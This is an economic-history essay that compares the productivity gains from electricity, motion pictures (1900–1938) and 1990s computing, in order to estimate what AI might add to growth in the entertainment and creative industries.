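Suppose bakers buy better ovens, builders learn to pour concrete faster and railways close their emptiest lines, and productivity rises by 2 per cent in all three industries over a decade. A Harberger diagram would show this as pure "yeast", or evenly spread growth, even though the three improvements are unrelated. In the 2015 version of their paper, Bakker and colleagues argue that American growth was of this kind, with many separate improvements, or "mushrooms", that happened to occur almost everywhere.

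Some of the separate causes are known. During the Depression, railways under financial pressure closed track, and many of the least productive car plants shut for good. Farmers gained from pesticides and animal medicines as well as from tractors. The ranking of industries by TFP growth also changed a great deal from one period to the next, which suggests that no single technology was behind it. (A single technology that reached different industries at different times could produce the same result, however, so the changing ranks don't settle the matter.)

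To explain why so many industries improved at once if the causes were separate, Bakker and colleagues point to conditions that helped American firms adopt new methods of every kind. The share of 14- to 17-year-olds in high school rose from 11 per cent in 1900 to 68 per cent in 1938, and competition put pressure on firms that fell behind.

German manufacturers also had electricity, and in modern industries such as chemicals they used much the same techniques as American manufacturers. Yet their output per hour fell from 60 per cent of the American level in 1909 to 45 per cent in 1936. Slightly over half of the 1936 gap arose because German manufacturers used similar methods less efficiently.

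If productivity rose in most industries over the next decade, that alone would not prove that AI's gains were widespread. Economists would still have to show that productivity rose more where firms used AI more. Like the comparison for electricity, a comparison between industries would miss any benefit that all of them shared. Before-and-after records of individual firms, like Damron's, would help.

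The history of electricity also counts against the view that gains will be concentrated in the industries closest to the new technology. Companies that made electrical equipment or sold power contributed little directly, and most of electricity's benefit, whatever its size, appeared among their customers.

The 40-year delay may not apply to AI either. Firms can use AI through computers and internet connections they already have, whereas much of North Carolina was far from any power line in 1912. The time firms need to reorganise work is the part of the delay most likely to recur.

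Electricity also suggests how much growth to expect from a general-purpose technology. The 14 per cent estimate implies 0.23 percentage points of TFP growth a year in electricity's best decade, about the same as Arnon's forecast for AI at its peak. David's estimate implies roughly 0.65 points, from multiplying half of the 5-point rise in manufacturing by manufacturing's share of the economy, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's forecast for AI. These estimates differ by a factor of almost three, so people who agree that AI will be the next electricity can still expect very different gains.

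## What happened when motion pictures made entertainment cheap

Spectator entertainment improved faster than any other American industry in the decades when factories were adopting electric motors, mainly because of the cinema. This makes film the closest historical test of the idea that AI's largest gains will come from entertainment. Like AI, film offered a much cheaper version of something people already enjoyed, and everyone could see the change. Gerben Bakker's *Time and Productivity Growth in Services* (2009) estimates how much film added to the US economy between 1900, shortly before cinemas spread, and 1938, when films had replaced most live shows and television had not yet arrived.

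Before film, performers could entertain only as many people as fitted into the room. At nineteen, Charlie Chaplin played three London music halls a night, travelling between them by private bus. Five years later, audiences could watch him in thousands of places on the same evening, because film had turned a performance into a non-rival good, one that any number of people can enjoy without leaving less for others. His pay rose from $150 a week in 1913 to about $13,000 in 1918, which was still a tiny part of the gain.

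In Boston in 1909, an opera ticket cost $2 and a cinema ticket 10 cents. Cinemas had existed for only three or four years but already held 52 per cent of the city's seats for theatrical entertainment. But if every seat in Boston had sold, cinemas would have taken only 15 per cent of the ticket revenue. Cheap films first displaced the companies that toured small towns. After sound arrived in 1927, films also displaced much of the live entertainment in big cities. By 1938 Americans spent $5.11 a head on films and 45 cents on theatre.

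### Counting spectator-hours

Bakker compares plays with films by measuring the output of both in spectator-hours. A spectator-hour is one person watching for one hour. A 1,000-seat theatre that puts on a two-hour show produces 2,000 spectator-hours, and if it is 70 per cent full it sells 1,400 of them.

Economists had often used the number of workers or the amount of capital as a stand-in for a service's output. That makes productivity growth almost impossible to find, because it assumes that output rises only as fast as inputs do. The hours audiences spend watching are a natural measure of entertainment output, because people can't pay someone else to enjoy a film for them the way they can pay someone to do their laundry.

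| US spectator entertainment | 1900 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectator-hours sold | 249 million | 7,038 million |
| Spectator-hours per person | 3.3 | 54 |
| Hours worked in the industry | 200 million | 360 million |
| Capital, in 1938 dollars | $176 million | $1,086 million |
| Price of a spectator-hour, in 1938 dollars | 61 cents | 10 cents |
| Spending on tickets, in 1938 dollars | $151 million | $721 million |

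The industry sold 28 times as many hours of entertainment with less than twice as much labour, and the price per hour fell by five sixths.

Growth accounting shows how much of this expansion came from extra inputs. Output grew by 9.2 per cent a year. Capital grew by 4.9 per cent a year and made up about a quarter of costs, so it accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth. Extra hours of work account for another 1.2 points, and better-educated workers for 0.9. The remaining 5.9 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

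Prices provide a second estimate of TFP growth. If a product gets cheaper even though its maker pays more for labour and capital, the maker must have become more efficient. Ticket prices fell by 4.6 per cent a year relative to other prices, while the industry's input costs rose by about 1.6 per cent a year. This implies TFP growth of 6.2 per cent a year.

No other well-measured industry matched this growth over the whole period, although a few exceeded it for a decade or two. Rubber products and electric utilities came closest, at 5.4 and 5.2 per cent a year. The improvement came almost entirely from film. Bakker estimates that TFP grew 7.8 per cent a year in cinema and 0.6 per cent in live entertainment.

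The figures for 1900 are rough. Bakker estimated the average ticket price from theatre histories and guessed that a typical theatre cost $35,000 to build. Where he had little evidence, he chose values that would lower his estimate of productivity growth. The main result does not depend on the exact ticket price. If tickets in 1900 had cost 30 per cent less, the same spending would have bought more hours, and TFP growth would still have been about 4.9 per cent a year.

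### Why the whole economy gained so little

Entertainment averaged about 0.6 per cent of GDP over the period, and its TFP grew by 5.9 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.036 percentage points a year, or 3.2 per cent of national TFP growth. Adding the industry's extra capital, and the gain from moving labour and capital into a more efficient industry, brings the contribution to 0.043 points a year. US GDP grew by 2.27 per cent a year, so entertainment supplied about 1.9 per cent of that growth. These figures measure output and don't capture how much people enjoyed the entertainment.

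The later study of 38 industries put entertainment's share of national TFP growth lower, at about 2 per cent, because it gave the industry a smaller weight and found slightly slower growth there and faster growth elsewhere. It also has figures for each decade, unlike the comparison of 1900 with 1938. Bakker and colleagues estimate that entertainment's TFP grew by 10.8 per cent a year between 1909 and 1919, and by 3 to 4.5 per cent a year in the other periods. Entertainment contributed almost 8 per cent of national TFP growth in that decade, partly because many other industries were doing badly.

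In a preliminary comparison, Bakker's *At the origins of increased productivity growth in services* found that entertainment accounted for a similar share of national TFP growth in Britain, France and the United States, between 1.5 and 1.7 per cent.

One reason the total is small is that prices fell almost as fast as productivity rose, so most of the gain went to audiences. If ticket prices had stayed high while sales grew 28-fold, entertainment would have become a very large industry. Exports added little, since Hollywood's foreign earnings were perhaps a tenth of what Americans spent on films at home. And however cheap films became, people had limited time to watch them.

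Film also had few uses outside entertainment. Like a general-purpose technology, it needed many improvements and spread to almost every town. But electric motors let factories rearrange their whole floors, and film had no comparable use in manufacturing. Bakker attributes to the cinema 3.8 per cent of the fall in production costs across the US economy between 1900 and 1938. The comparable figure for steam power in Britain between 1870 and 1910 is about 9 per cent.

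The 2009 paper describes cinema's contribution as "not unlike" that of other new industries. The published version, *How Motion Pictures Industrialized Entertainment* (Bakker, 2012), calls it "much smaller" than that of steam, railways or electricity, though "not insignificant". The later wording fits the numbers better. The article also suggests that an observer at the time might have said that "motion pictures are everywhere except in the productivity statistics."

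The creative sector now makes up about 2.4 per cent of US GDP, so AI would start from a larger base. If AI raised TFP across the whole sector by 5.9 per cent a year, the sector would add 0.14 of a percentage point a year to measured growth. That is about twice Acemoglu's forecast for all uses of AI, but less than the peak in Arnon's forecast. Publishers, broadcasters and theatre companies would all have to raise productivity as fast as the fastest-improving industry of the early twentieth century. At that rate, film and sound recording alone would add about 0.02 points.

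### What the same hours would have cost live

Another way to value the cinema is to work out what its audiences would have paid for the same hours of live entertainment. Economists call the difference "social savings", a method that Robert Fogel made popular in the 1960s with a study of American railways. For film in 1938 the calculation is:

social savings = (price of a live hour − price of a film hour) × film hours sold

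An hour of live entertainment cost 37.4 cents and an hour of film cost 9.6 cents. Cinemas sold 6.9 billion hours, so the saving comes to $1.9 billion, or 2.2 per cent of GDP.

This is an upper limit on what consumers gained from lower costs, because it assumes they would have bought just as many hours at almost four times the price, spending $2.6 billion instead of $663 million. They would more likely have gone out less. If they had kept their spending the same and bought fewer hours, the loss of cheap films would have cost them about $900 million in consumer surplus, or 1 per cent of GDP.

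The upper limit is only as reliable as the live price, which Bakker estimated by assuming that tickets outside Broadway cost a third as much as Broadway tickets. If live shows had still cost what they did in 1900, the limit would be about 4 per cent of GDP. The calculation also leaves out anything that film could do and theatre could not, such as showing an actor's face in close-up to a thousand people. Social savings may therefore be the wrong measure if AI entertainment is valuable because it is new in kind. For cheaper versions of existing entertainment, though, even the upper limit is modest after 38 years of rapid progress.

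### How the choice of measure changes the result

The 5.9 per cent figure depends on treating all hours as equal. Bakker also tried other ways of valuing them:

| How the study values an hour | Output growth per year | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour counts the same | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| By its ticket price, adjusted for general inflation | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| By the average hourly wage, as the value of the spectator's time | 12.3% | 9.0% |
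| By ticket price and time together | 9.2% | 5.9% |

Valuing each hour by ticket prices makes it count for less as tickets get cheaper. Cheaper tickets, the main benefit of the cinema, then look like a loss, and TFP growth almost disappears. Valuing each hour by wages makes it count for more as wages rise, but American wages rose for reasons that had little to do with films. The last row matches the first only because the fall in ticket prices and the rise in wages happened to cancel out.

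GDP can capture gains of this kind, despite the low figure of 0.9 per cent, if statisticians adjust spending on entertainment with its own price index. But the index has to treat a film as a cheaper substitute for a play. If it tracks film and theatre prices separately, it shows no fall in price when someone switches from a 60-cent play to a 10-cent film. Official price indexes for 1929 to 1938 imply that entertainment output shrank by about 0.5 per cent a year, just as sound films were taking over. Statisticians will face the same problem if a cheap AI-made series replaces an expensive one.

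An hour of film was also probably worth less than an hour of theatre. In 1938 people who chose live shows paid almost four times as much per hour. If that difference reflected quality, the 7 billion hours sold in 1938 would be equivalent to only 1.9 billion hours of live entertainment, and TFP growth would drop to about 2.2 per cent a year. This adjustment is probably too large, since the live shows that survived until 1938 were often the most expensive kind.

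A count of hours also ignores improvements in quality. Audiences in 1938 got sound, long features and often air conditioning. Bakker cites Robert Lamson's study of American cinemas between 1947 and 1964, in which allowing for improvements such as less crowding and more parking raised estimated TFP growth from zero to 2.7 per cent a year. The true figure for 1900 to 1938 could therefore be above or below 5.9 per cent. But even if its TFP had grown twice as fast, an industry that made up 0.6 per cent of GDP would have added less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to economic growth.

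### When a good becomes 90 per cent cheaper

Whether a cheaper good stays a small part of the economy depends on its elasticity of substitution. A simple model shows how much this matters.

Suppose consumers spend a share s of their money on entertainment, its price falls from 1 to p, and other prices stay the same. The elasticity of substitution is σ. When the price falls to p, the quantity of entertainment people buy, relative to everything else, is multiplied by p^(−σ). Each unit costs p, so spending on entertainment relative to everything else is multiplied by p × p^(−σ), or p^(1−σ). Entertainment's new share of spending is therefore:

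new share = s × p^(1−σ) / (s × p^(1−σ) + 1 − s)

The gain in real income follows from this share. Each time the price falls by another 1 per cent, the cost of living falls by 1 per cent multiplied by whatever share of spending entertainment has at that point. Adding up all these small steps, from the old price to the new one, gives the price index for the whole cost of living:

P = (s × p^(1−σ) + 1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

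Real income rises by 1/P − 1. If σ is exactly 1, the share never changes and the index is simply p^s.

If a good accounts for 1 per cent of spending and becomes 90 per cent cheaper, s is 0.01 and p is 0.1. With σ at 2, p^(1−σ) is 10, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09, and real income rises by 9 per cent. With σ at 0.5, the bracket is 0.993, its square is 0.986, and real income rises by 1.4 per cent.

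| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in real income | Share of spending afterwards | Quantity bought afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | 2.3% | 1% | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 9% | 9% | 92 times as much |

Consumers gain from the rise in real income, which also appears in measured output if statisticians record the full fall in price. A sector that becomes ten times as productive brings the same gains, because it can sell at a tenth of the price.

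Film's history gives some idea of the elasticity. Between 1900 and 1938, entertainment's share of GDP rose from 0.44 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, while its relative price fell to a sixth of its 1900 level. If the lower price caused the whole rise, the elasticity was about 1.4.

That is probably too high, because people were also getting richer, and as they did, they spent a larger share of their money on films. Bakker had earlier found that a 1 per cent rise in income raised spending on films by 2.3 per cent in 1918 and 1.5 per cent in 1935. If we assume 2 per cent for the whole period, allowing for the growth of GDP per person lowers the elasticity to about 1.2. With that value, the formula gives a rise of a little under 1 per cent in Americans' real income from 38 years of cheaper entertainment.

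An estimate based on two years is imprecise, but this one suggests that entertainment was in the middle of the table, not in the bottom row, which covers goods that come to dominate spending once they are cheap.

### The limit set by leisure time

The elasticity for entertainment is probably lower today. In 1900 the average American bought 3.3 hours of entertainment a year, so there was room for a very large increase, and even by 1938 the total was only about an hour a week. Someone who watches three hours a day has much less room. For that person, the tenfold increase that goes with an elasticity of 1 would mean watching 30 hours a day, and even the increase in the top row of the table would mean more than nine.

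If people cannot watch more than they do now, the elasticity of hours watched is zero. A 90 per cent price cut then saves them 90 per cent of what they spent on the good. Real income rises by 0.9 per cent, and the good's share of spending falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Most people are somewhere in between, because they can give up other things to watch more. What they weigh up is the "full cost" of an hour, meaning the ticket price plus the value of their time. Valuing time at the average wage, Bakker found that this cost was the same in both years:

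| Cost of a spectator-hour, in 1938 dollars | 1900 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 61 cents | 10 cents |
| Spectator's time | 27 cents | 78 cents |
| Full cost | 88 cents | 88 cents |

For this reason, Bakker attributes the surge in demand to rising incomes rather than cheaper tickets. That seems to understate the effect of ticket prices. If tickets had still cost 61 cents in 1938, the full cost would have been $1.39, more than 50% above the actual figure. Film did not make an evening out cheaper overall, but it prevented rising wages from making it a luxury.

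Lower prices cannot have the same effect again, because the money price is now a small part of the full cost. At 33 cents an hour, the streaming subscription in the earlier example is about 2 per cent of the full cost for someone whose free time is worth $15 an hour. Even if demand responded strongly, with each 1 per cent fall in the full cost raising viewing by 2 per cent, free streaming would add only about 8 minutes to three hours of daily viewing. In 1900, when tickets made up 69 per cent of the full cost, a cut in ticket prices would have had a far larger effect.

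The economist Gary Becker argued that this limit applies to all consumption. As goods become more abundant, people's time becomes more valuable, because nobody can produce more of it. Entertainment is an extreme case because it takes a lot of time and few other resources.

Entertainment can get around the limit on people's time in two ways. Some of it, such as music that people play while they work or drive, needs no time of its own. AI could also add to consumer surplus by making each hour more enjoyable instead of cheaper. But spending on entertainment will rise only if sellers can charge for the improvement, which is difficult when many companies have the same AI tools. An elasticity below 1 therefore looks like the better assumption for measured output, and it implies that the creative sector's share of spending will shrink as its products get cheaper.

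### Live performance and the cost disease

Many economists saw the performing arts as an industry whose productivity hardly grew. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, observed that output per hour in the American economy had risen by about 2 per cent a year for half a century, but that live performance left little room for saving labour. The standard example is a string quartet. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains that playing a Beethoven quartet still takes four musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but the musicians now earn far more than Beethoven's contemporaries did. Because they could take other jobs, an ensemble has to raise their pay in line with wages elsewhere.

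Suppose workers outside the arts produce 2 per cent more each year, and wages rise everywhere at the same rate. A factory's labour cost per chair stays the same, while an orchestra's cost per concert rises by 2 per cent a year and doubles in 35 years. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease, and *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) extended it from the arts to the whole economy. Baqaee and Farhi found that slowly improving industries had held back American growth after 1948 for this reason.

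The cinema study seems to contradict this, since it found the fastest productivity growth in the industry that was the textbook case of stagnation. The disagreement is mostly about what belongs in the industry. Baumol and Bowen studied live performance, especially orchestras and theatre. In *Structural Change and the Growth Contribution of Services*, an earlier version of the cinema study, Bakker (2007) counted films and live shows as one market and included popular forms such as vaudeville. If everyone who hears a quartet's recordings counts toward its output, the quartet's productivity has risen enormously. In the 2009 paper, Bakker compares leaving out recordings to judging the textile industry since 1750 by the output of village tailors.

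The wider definition is more convincing for the years before 1940, because audiences left theatres for cinemas in large numbers. By the 1960s most of the live theatre that remained was either subsidised or sold at a premium, so it was no longer a close substitute for film. Even the figures for live entertainment between 1900 and 1938 partly support the cost disease theory. Output per hour worked rose by 2.3 per cent a year, but mostly because of extra capital and better-educated workers, and total factor productivity grew by only 0.6 per cent a year, about half the national rate.

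Productivity in cinemas has since grown slowly too. The St. Louis Fed's data series *Labor Productivity for Information* shows that output per hour in American cinemas rose by about a quarter between 1987 and 2017, or 0.7 per cent a year. Once films had replaced live performers, cinemas had little labour left to save. In this respect film was more like the light bulb than the dynamo. However, BNN Bloomberg's *We wish to be entertained in person* reports some recent productivity gains in casinos, gyms and bowling centres, which people also attend in person.

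Spending has also moved back towards live performance. In 1938 Americans spent eleven times as much on cinema tickets as on live entertainment. By 1988 admissions to the performing arts brought in $4.4 billion and cinemas $4.2 billion, according to Americans for the Arts' *The Arts in the GNP Revisited*. Television and home video account for much of the cinemas' decline, so the shift was only partly a return to live performance. But they were cheaper ways to watch a recording, while concert seats remained scarce and their prices could hold up. If AI makes recordings cheaper still, live performance could take a growing share of entertainment spending. The creative sector's average productivity would then grow more slowly than the progress in AI-made films and songs would suggest.

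## Where computing's gains appeared

The joke that motion pictures were everywhere except in the productivity statistics adapts a line the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review on 12 July 1987. Reed College's *Case of the Day* quotes the original: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Eight years later American productivity growth sped up sharply, and economists began to argue about how much of the increase was due to computers. The statistics are detailed enough to separate the industries that made the new technology from those that used it, which is hard to do for electricity.

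### Why computers were missing from the figures

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews the usual explanations for the paradox, one of which is that computers made up only a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) gives figures that support this explanation. In the first half of the 1990s, American firms' stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year, but hardware earned only 1.4 per cent of business income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Oliner and Sichel had concluded in 1994 that the apparent puzzle came from unrealistic expectations.

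Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 2.5 per cent between 1995 and 2000, according to *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007). It rose again after 2000, to just over 2.8 per cent, before slowing. The boom lasted from about 1995 to about 2004.

### Making computers and using them

A better computer can raise productivity in two places. The factory that makes it gets more computing power out of the same workers and materials, so its total factor productivity (TFP) grows. The insurer that buys it gives each clerk more equipment, which raises output per hour but not necessarily TFP. Growth accounting keeps these effects apart:

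growth in output per hour = contribution of extra capital per hour + contribution of better-qualified workers + TFP growth

Each kind of capital contributes to labor productivity growth by the growth in that capital per hour worked, multiplied by its share of business income. Computers earn a large income relative to their price because they lose value quickly. Oliner and Sichel estimated that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn about 68 per cent of its value in a year. About 30 percentage points of that covered depreciation, 34 covered the fall in computer prices, and 4 were an ordinary return on the investment.

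Oliner and Sichel estimated that output per hour grew about 1 percentage point faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. The use of computers, software and communication equipment accounted for almost half a point of the increase. More efficient production of computers and the chips inside them accounted for another quarter of a point, bringing the total to about two-thirds of the increase. Oliner and Sichel inferred the TFP growth of computer and chip makers from prices, much as Bakker did with cinema tickets.

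Robert Gordon, the economist who wrote about the "great inventions", agreed that there were gains from making computers but not from using them. He thought much of the speed-up was a temporary effect of the economic boom, and that computer manufacturing explained all of the lasting improvement. Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve went further and estimated that computer hardware had reduced growth since the mid-1970s, because installing it disrupted firms' normal work. Oliner and Sichel replied that Kiley's model exaggerates this disruption.

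Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh used a broader measure of output that includes the services people get from their own homes and durable goods. Oliner and colleagues report that information technology also has a central role in this framework between 1995 and 2000, and a smaller one afterwards. The agreement is reassuring, but both teams use the same kind of accounting and would share its errors.

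Computer-making best supports the view that a small industry can matter a great deal. Gordon put computers at about 1.5 per cent of business output in the late 1990s, with output per hour growing by 35 per cent a year. Together, these figures imply that computer-making added about half a percentage point to annual business productivity growth. To contribute as much today, the creative sector, at 2.4 per cent of GDP, would need productivity growth of about 22 per cent a year, nearly four times the rate the cinema achieved.

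When a good gets cheaper, its share of output usually falls. Computers' share of business output instead rose as their prices plunged, from an average of only 0.9 per cent between 1972 and 1995, which suggests an elasticity of substitution above 1. Firms can find new uses for computing power with little or no limit, whereas viewers can only watch as much entertainment as their free time allows.

### Six industries out of 59

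*US Productivity Growth 1995-2000*, a 2001 study from the consultancy McKinsey's Global Institute, broke the boom down by industry. It found that labour productivity growth rose from 0.99 per cent a year in 1987–95 to 2.32 per cent in 1995–99. Six industries accounted for 1.32 points of the 1.33-point increase: wholesale trade, retail trade, securities trading, telecoms, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. Wholesale trade contributed the most. The other 53 industries, about 70 per cent of the economy, together added 0.01 of a point.

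That last figure is a net total for the 53 industries, of which 28 sped up and added 0.47 of a point, while 25 slowed down and subtracted 0.46. If we count only the industries that sped up, the six supplied about 74 per cent of the improvement, not 99 per cent. The gains were still concentrated, but the claim that six industries explain nearly all of them depends partly on subtracting the slowdowns from the other industries' gains.

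Sudden jumps in productivity growth in a few industries were also not new. In every year from 1983 to 1996, McKinsey found between two and 11 industries whose productivity growth had risen by at least 3 percentage points. The industries that jumped in 1995 together employed about 30 per cent of workers, compared with 3 to 13 per cent in the other years. This looks like Harberger's "mushrooms" pattern, except that two of the industries were very large.

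Heavy spending on computers did not guarantee faster productivity growth. Retail banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee between 1995 and 1999, yet their productivity growth slowed. Productivity growth also slowed at hotels after they invested in central reservation systems. Across all industries, McKinsey found almost no correlation between the rise in computer use and the rise in productivity growth.

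### What shops and wholesalers changed

*The acceleration in U.S. total factor productivity after 1995* (Fernald and Ramnath, 2004) measures TFP instead of output per hour, which removes the direct effect of buying more equipment. The last column of the table below multiplies each industry's speed-up by its share of the economy in 2000.

| Industry | Share of economy | TFP growth per year, 1990–95 | TFP growth per year, 1995–2000 | Contribution to the speed-up (points) |
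|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 11.8% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 0.53 |
| Wholesale trade | 9.2% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 0.34 |
| Finance and insurance | 10.7% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0.32 |
| Makers of computers and electronics | 5.3% | 5.5% | 11.0% | 0.29 |
| All other industries | 63.0% | | | −0.31 |
| Private non-farm economy | 100% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 1.17 |

Retailers and wholesalers accounted for about three-quarters of the total, and retailers alone contributed nearly twice as much as the industries that made the computers. Retailers' capital and hours worked both grew more slowly after 1995 than before, so buying more equipment does not alone explain their contribution.

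Much of the change in general stores began with Wal-Mart. In 1995 the chain had 27 per cent of the market and was 48 per cent more productive than its competitors. It ran very large stores, bought centrally, and shared sales data with suppliers by computer, so the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble could plan its production and deliveries around what Wal-Mart was selling. Wal-Mart delivered to its stores every day, while its rival Kmart delivered every five days.

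Competitors copied these methods, and their productivity rose by 28 per cent between 1995 and 1999. Some improvements were tiny, such as adding a coiled wire to barcode scanners so that checkout staff no longer had to lift heavy goods. Others, such as the size of the stores, had little to do with computers. Online shopping added less than 0.01 of a percentage point to the speed-up in national productivity growth.

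Drug wholesalers automated their warehouses with barcodes, scanners, picking machines and stock-tracking software. Most of the technology dated from before 1995. The wholesalers adopted it because large retailers were pressing them to cut prices.

Not all of this came from better technique. McKinsey attributed almost half of the jump in general stores to customers choosing more expensive goods, and half of the jump in securities trading to the soaring stock market. But shops and warehouses are the kind of ordinary business that people who expect diffuse gains have in mind. The third view also has some support, since a few industries produced most of the gains, though few people would have picked those industries in 1987.

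### How later studies changed the picture

By 2007, revised data had strengthened the evidence that computers sped up productivity growth in the late 1990s, but weakened it for later years. Oliner and colleagues found that making and using information technology more than accounted for the speed-up between 1995 and 2000. After 2000 its contribution fell, yet productivity grew even faster because total factor productivity growth picked up in the rest of the economy. Information technology explained about two-thirds of the improvement from 1995 to 2006.

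The industries leading productivity growth also changed. In 37 of 60 industries, productivity growth either sped up after 1995 and slowed after 2000 or did the reverse. Some of the gains in the early 2000s probably came from cost-cutting, since productivity tended to rise most in the industries whose profits had fallen most.

McKinsey's finding that computer use and productivity were unrelated has not held up well. McKinsey compared the two over the same years. Oliner and colleagues instead identified industries that already relied heavily on information technology, and found a link between that reliance and productivity growth in the 1990s, though not after 2000. Fernald and Ramnath cite a study of 527 large firms in which the full benefits of computers took at least five to seven years to appear. With a delay that long, a comparison within five years would miss most of the effect.

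International evidence fits the same explanation. *Of Yeast and Mushrooms*, a study of seven rich countries between 1987 and 2003, found that investment in information technology was spread fairly evenly across industries, while TFP growth was much more concentrated. TFP growth became broader in the English-speaking countries, especially after 2000. So a technology's gains could be concentrated in a few industries after five years and more widely spread after ten.

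### The productivity J-curve

Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because they had to reorganise first. Reorganising also distorts productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that firms adopting a general-purpose technology invest heavily in things that national accounts measure poorly, such as new procedures and training. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are making these investments and overstate it when the investments pay off.

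Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and better software makes them about 2 per cent more productive each year. In the first two years the company diverts work worth 10 units to redesigning how it handles orders. In the third year everyone returns to normal work, and the new system adds 4 units.

| Year | Units the staff could make | Diverted to the redesign | Added by the new system | Units sold | True productivity growth | Official productivity growth |
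|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 102 | 10 | 0 | 92 | 2% | −8% |
| 2 | 104 | 10 | 0 | 94 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 4 | 110 | 2% | 17% |

The company's measured productivity falls in the first year because statisticians count the employees' hours but not the system they are building. It jumps in the third year, mostly because staff return to their old work. The extra 4 units are a return on the earlier investment, as if the company had bought a machine, but statisticians credit them to technical progress because nobody recorded the investment. Over the three years, official productivity rises by 10 per cent, although the true gain is 6 per cent.

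Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity (TFP) was 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017 when hidden investment in computer hardware and software is included. Their 2018 working paper put the gap at 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004. The two figures imply that official statistics understated annual TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates. This suggests that the United States as a whole was still in the early part of the curve more than twenty years after the boom began, mostly because firms kept investing in software.

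Oliner and colleagues find a different pattern. When they include hidden investment, productivity growth is higher than the official figures in the late 1990s and lower after 2000, as if the payoff had already begun. But they inferred hidden investment from firms' stocks of information technology, so when spending on computers slumped after 2000, their estimate had to fall too. Economists have no direct record of hidden investment, so both results depend on how they estimate it.

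Retail trade matches the example more closely, because its inputs grew faster before 1995 and its output grew faster afterwards. Sam Walton, Wal-Mart's founder, spent years touring competitors' shops and enrolled in an IBM course for retailers long before his company's methods affected national statistics.

### Digital music and unpredictable hits

Computing also made it much cheaper to record and distribute music. Revenue from recorded music collapsed once people could share files, so measured output is a poor guide to what listeners gained. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, which examines music released between 1980 and 2010, notes evidence that the quality of new music did not decline. One possible reason is that cheaper production let more firms release music, while internet radio and online reviewers helped listeners find the good records.

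The usual explanation for this benefit is the "long tail". A physical shop stocks only the most popular albums, but an online shop can stock everything, so people with rare tastes find something they like. The gain from each obscure album is small because few people want it.

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, argue that the larger gain comes from unexpected hits. Record companies have to decide which albums to make before they know which will succeed. When albums cost less to make, companies can take a chance on unpromising ones, and a few become hits.

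Suppose musicians could make nine albums. One would give listeners $100 of enjoyment, two would give $20 each, and the other six only $1 each, for a total of $146. At first the record companies can afford to release three. If they could identify the best three in advance, they would release $140 worth of enjoyment, and releasing the other six would add $6. If they had no idea which were best and picked three at random, they would release about $49 worth on average. Releasing the other six would then add about $97, roughly 16 times the $6 added when the companies could identify the best three.

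Record companies can only partly predict an album's appeal, so Aguiar and Waldfogel modelled how well they could forecast it. The number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that a tripling brought more than 15 times as much consumer surplus as the usual long-tail calculation implies. In the 2018 abstract, they describe the gain only as "substantially more", so the direction of the result looks safer than the exact multiple. Fifteen times a small gain may still be modest, and these figures do not show that the gain from music exceeded the gains from shops and warehouses.

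The result weakens the objection that AI entertainment would improve only viewers' least enjoyable hours. If success is unpredictable, some additional works will be better than what people now choose first, and will improve their most enjoyable hours. This requires that the additional works have a real chance of being excellent and that people can find the ones that are.

### From video games to AI chips

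Music shows that entertainment can be worth more to consumers than the revenue it earns. Video games helped pay for a technology that other industries later needed, a benefit that sector contributions also leave out.

A computer draws a moving scene by working out the colour of millions of points many times a second. The calculations are simple and mostly independent, so a chip that does thousands of them at once is much faster than one that does them in order. From the 1990s, companies such as Nvidia sold these graphics chips to people who wanted better-looking games. Training a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, also consists mostly of simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. In 2007 Nvidia released software that made it easier to use its chips for general calculation. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto,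 used two gaming cards to train a network that easily won a well-known image recognition contest. Its success persuaded many researchers to adopt the same approach.

Video game players mattered because a chip design, like a film, needs many buyers to cover its cost. Ten million players can pay for a $1 billion design at $100 each, but 10,000 scientists would have to pay $100,000 each. AI researchers in 2012 were too few and too poor to finance such chips, but they bought them at prices that millions of players had made possible.

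The games industry's contribution to AI is the best counterexample to the argument that the creative sector is too small to produce AI's largest gains. Hulten's theorem doesn't account for benefits that other industries receive without paying for them, so the games industry's share of GDP doesn't measure how much it contributed to AI.

Games probably made modern AI arrive sooner rather than making it possible, so they still don't deserve credit for everything AI produces. Engineers and film studios also bought graphics chips, and by 2015 Google was using AI chips of its own design, which shows that a company with enough need for such chips could pay for them without money from players. A fair estimate of games' contribution starts with how long modern AI would have been delayed without them.

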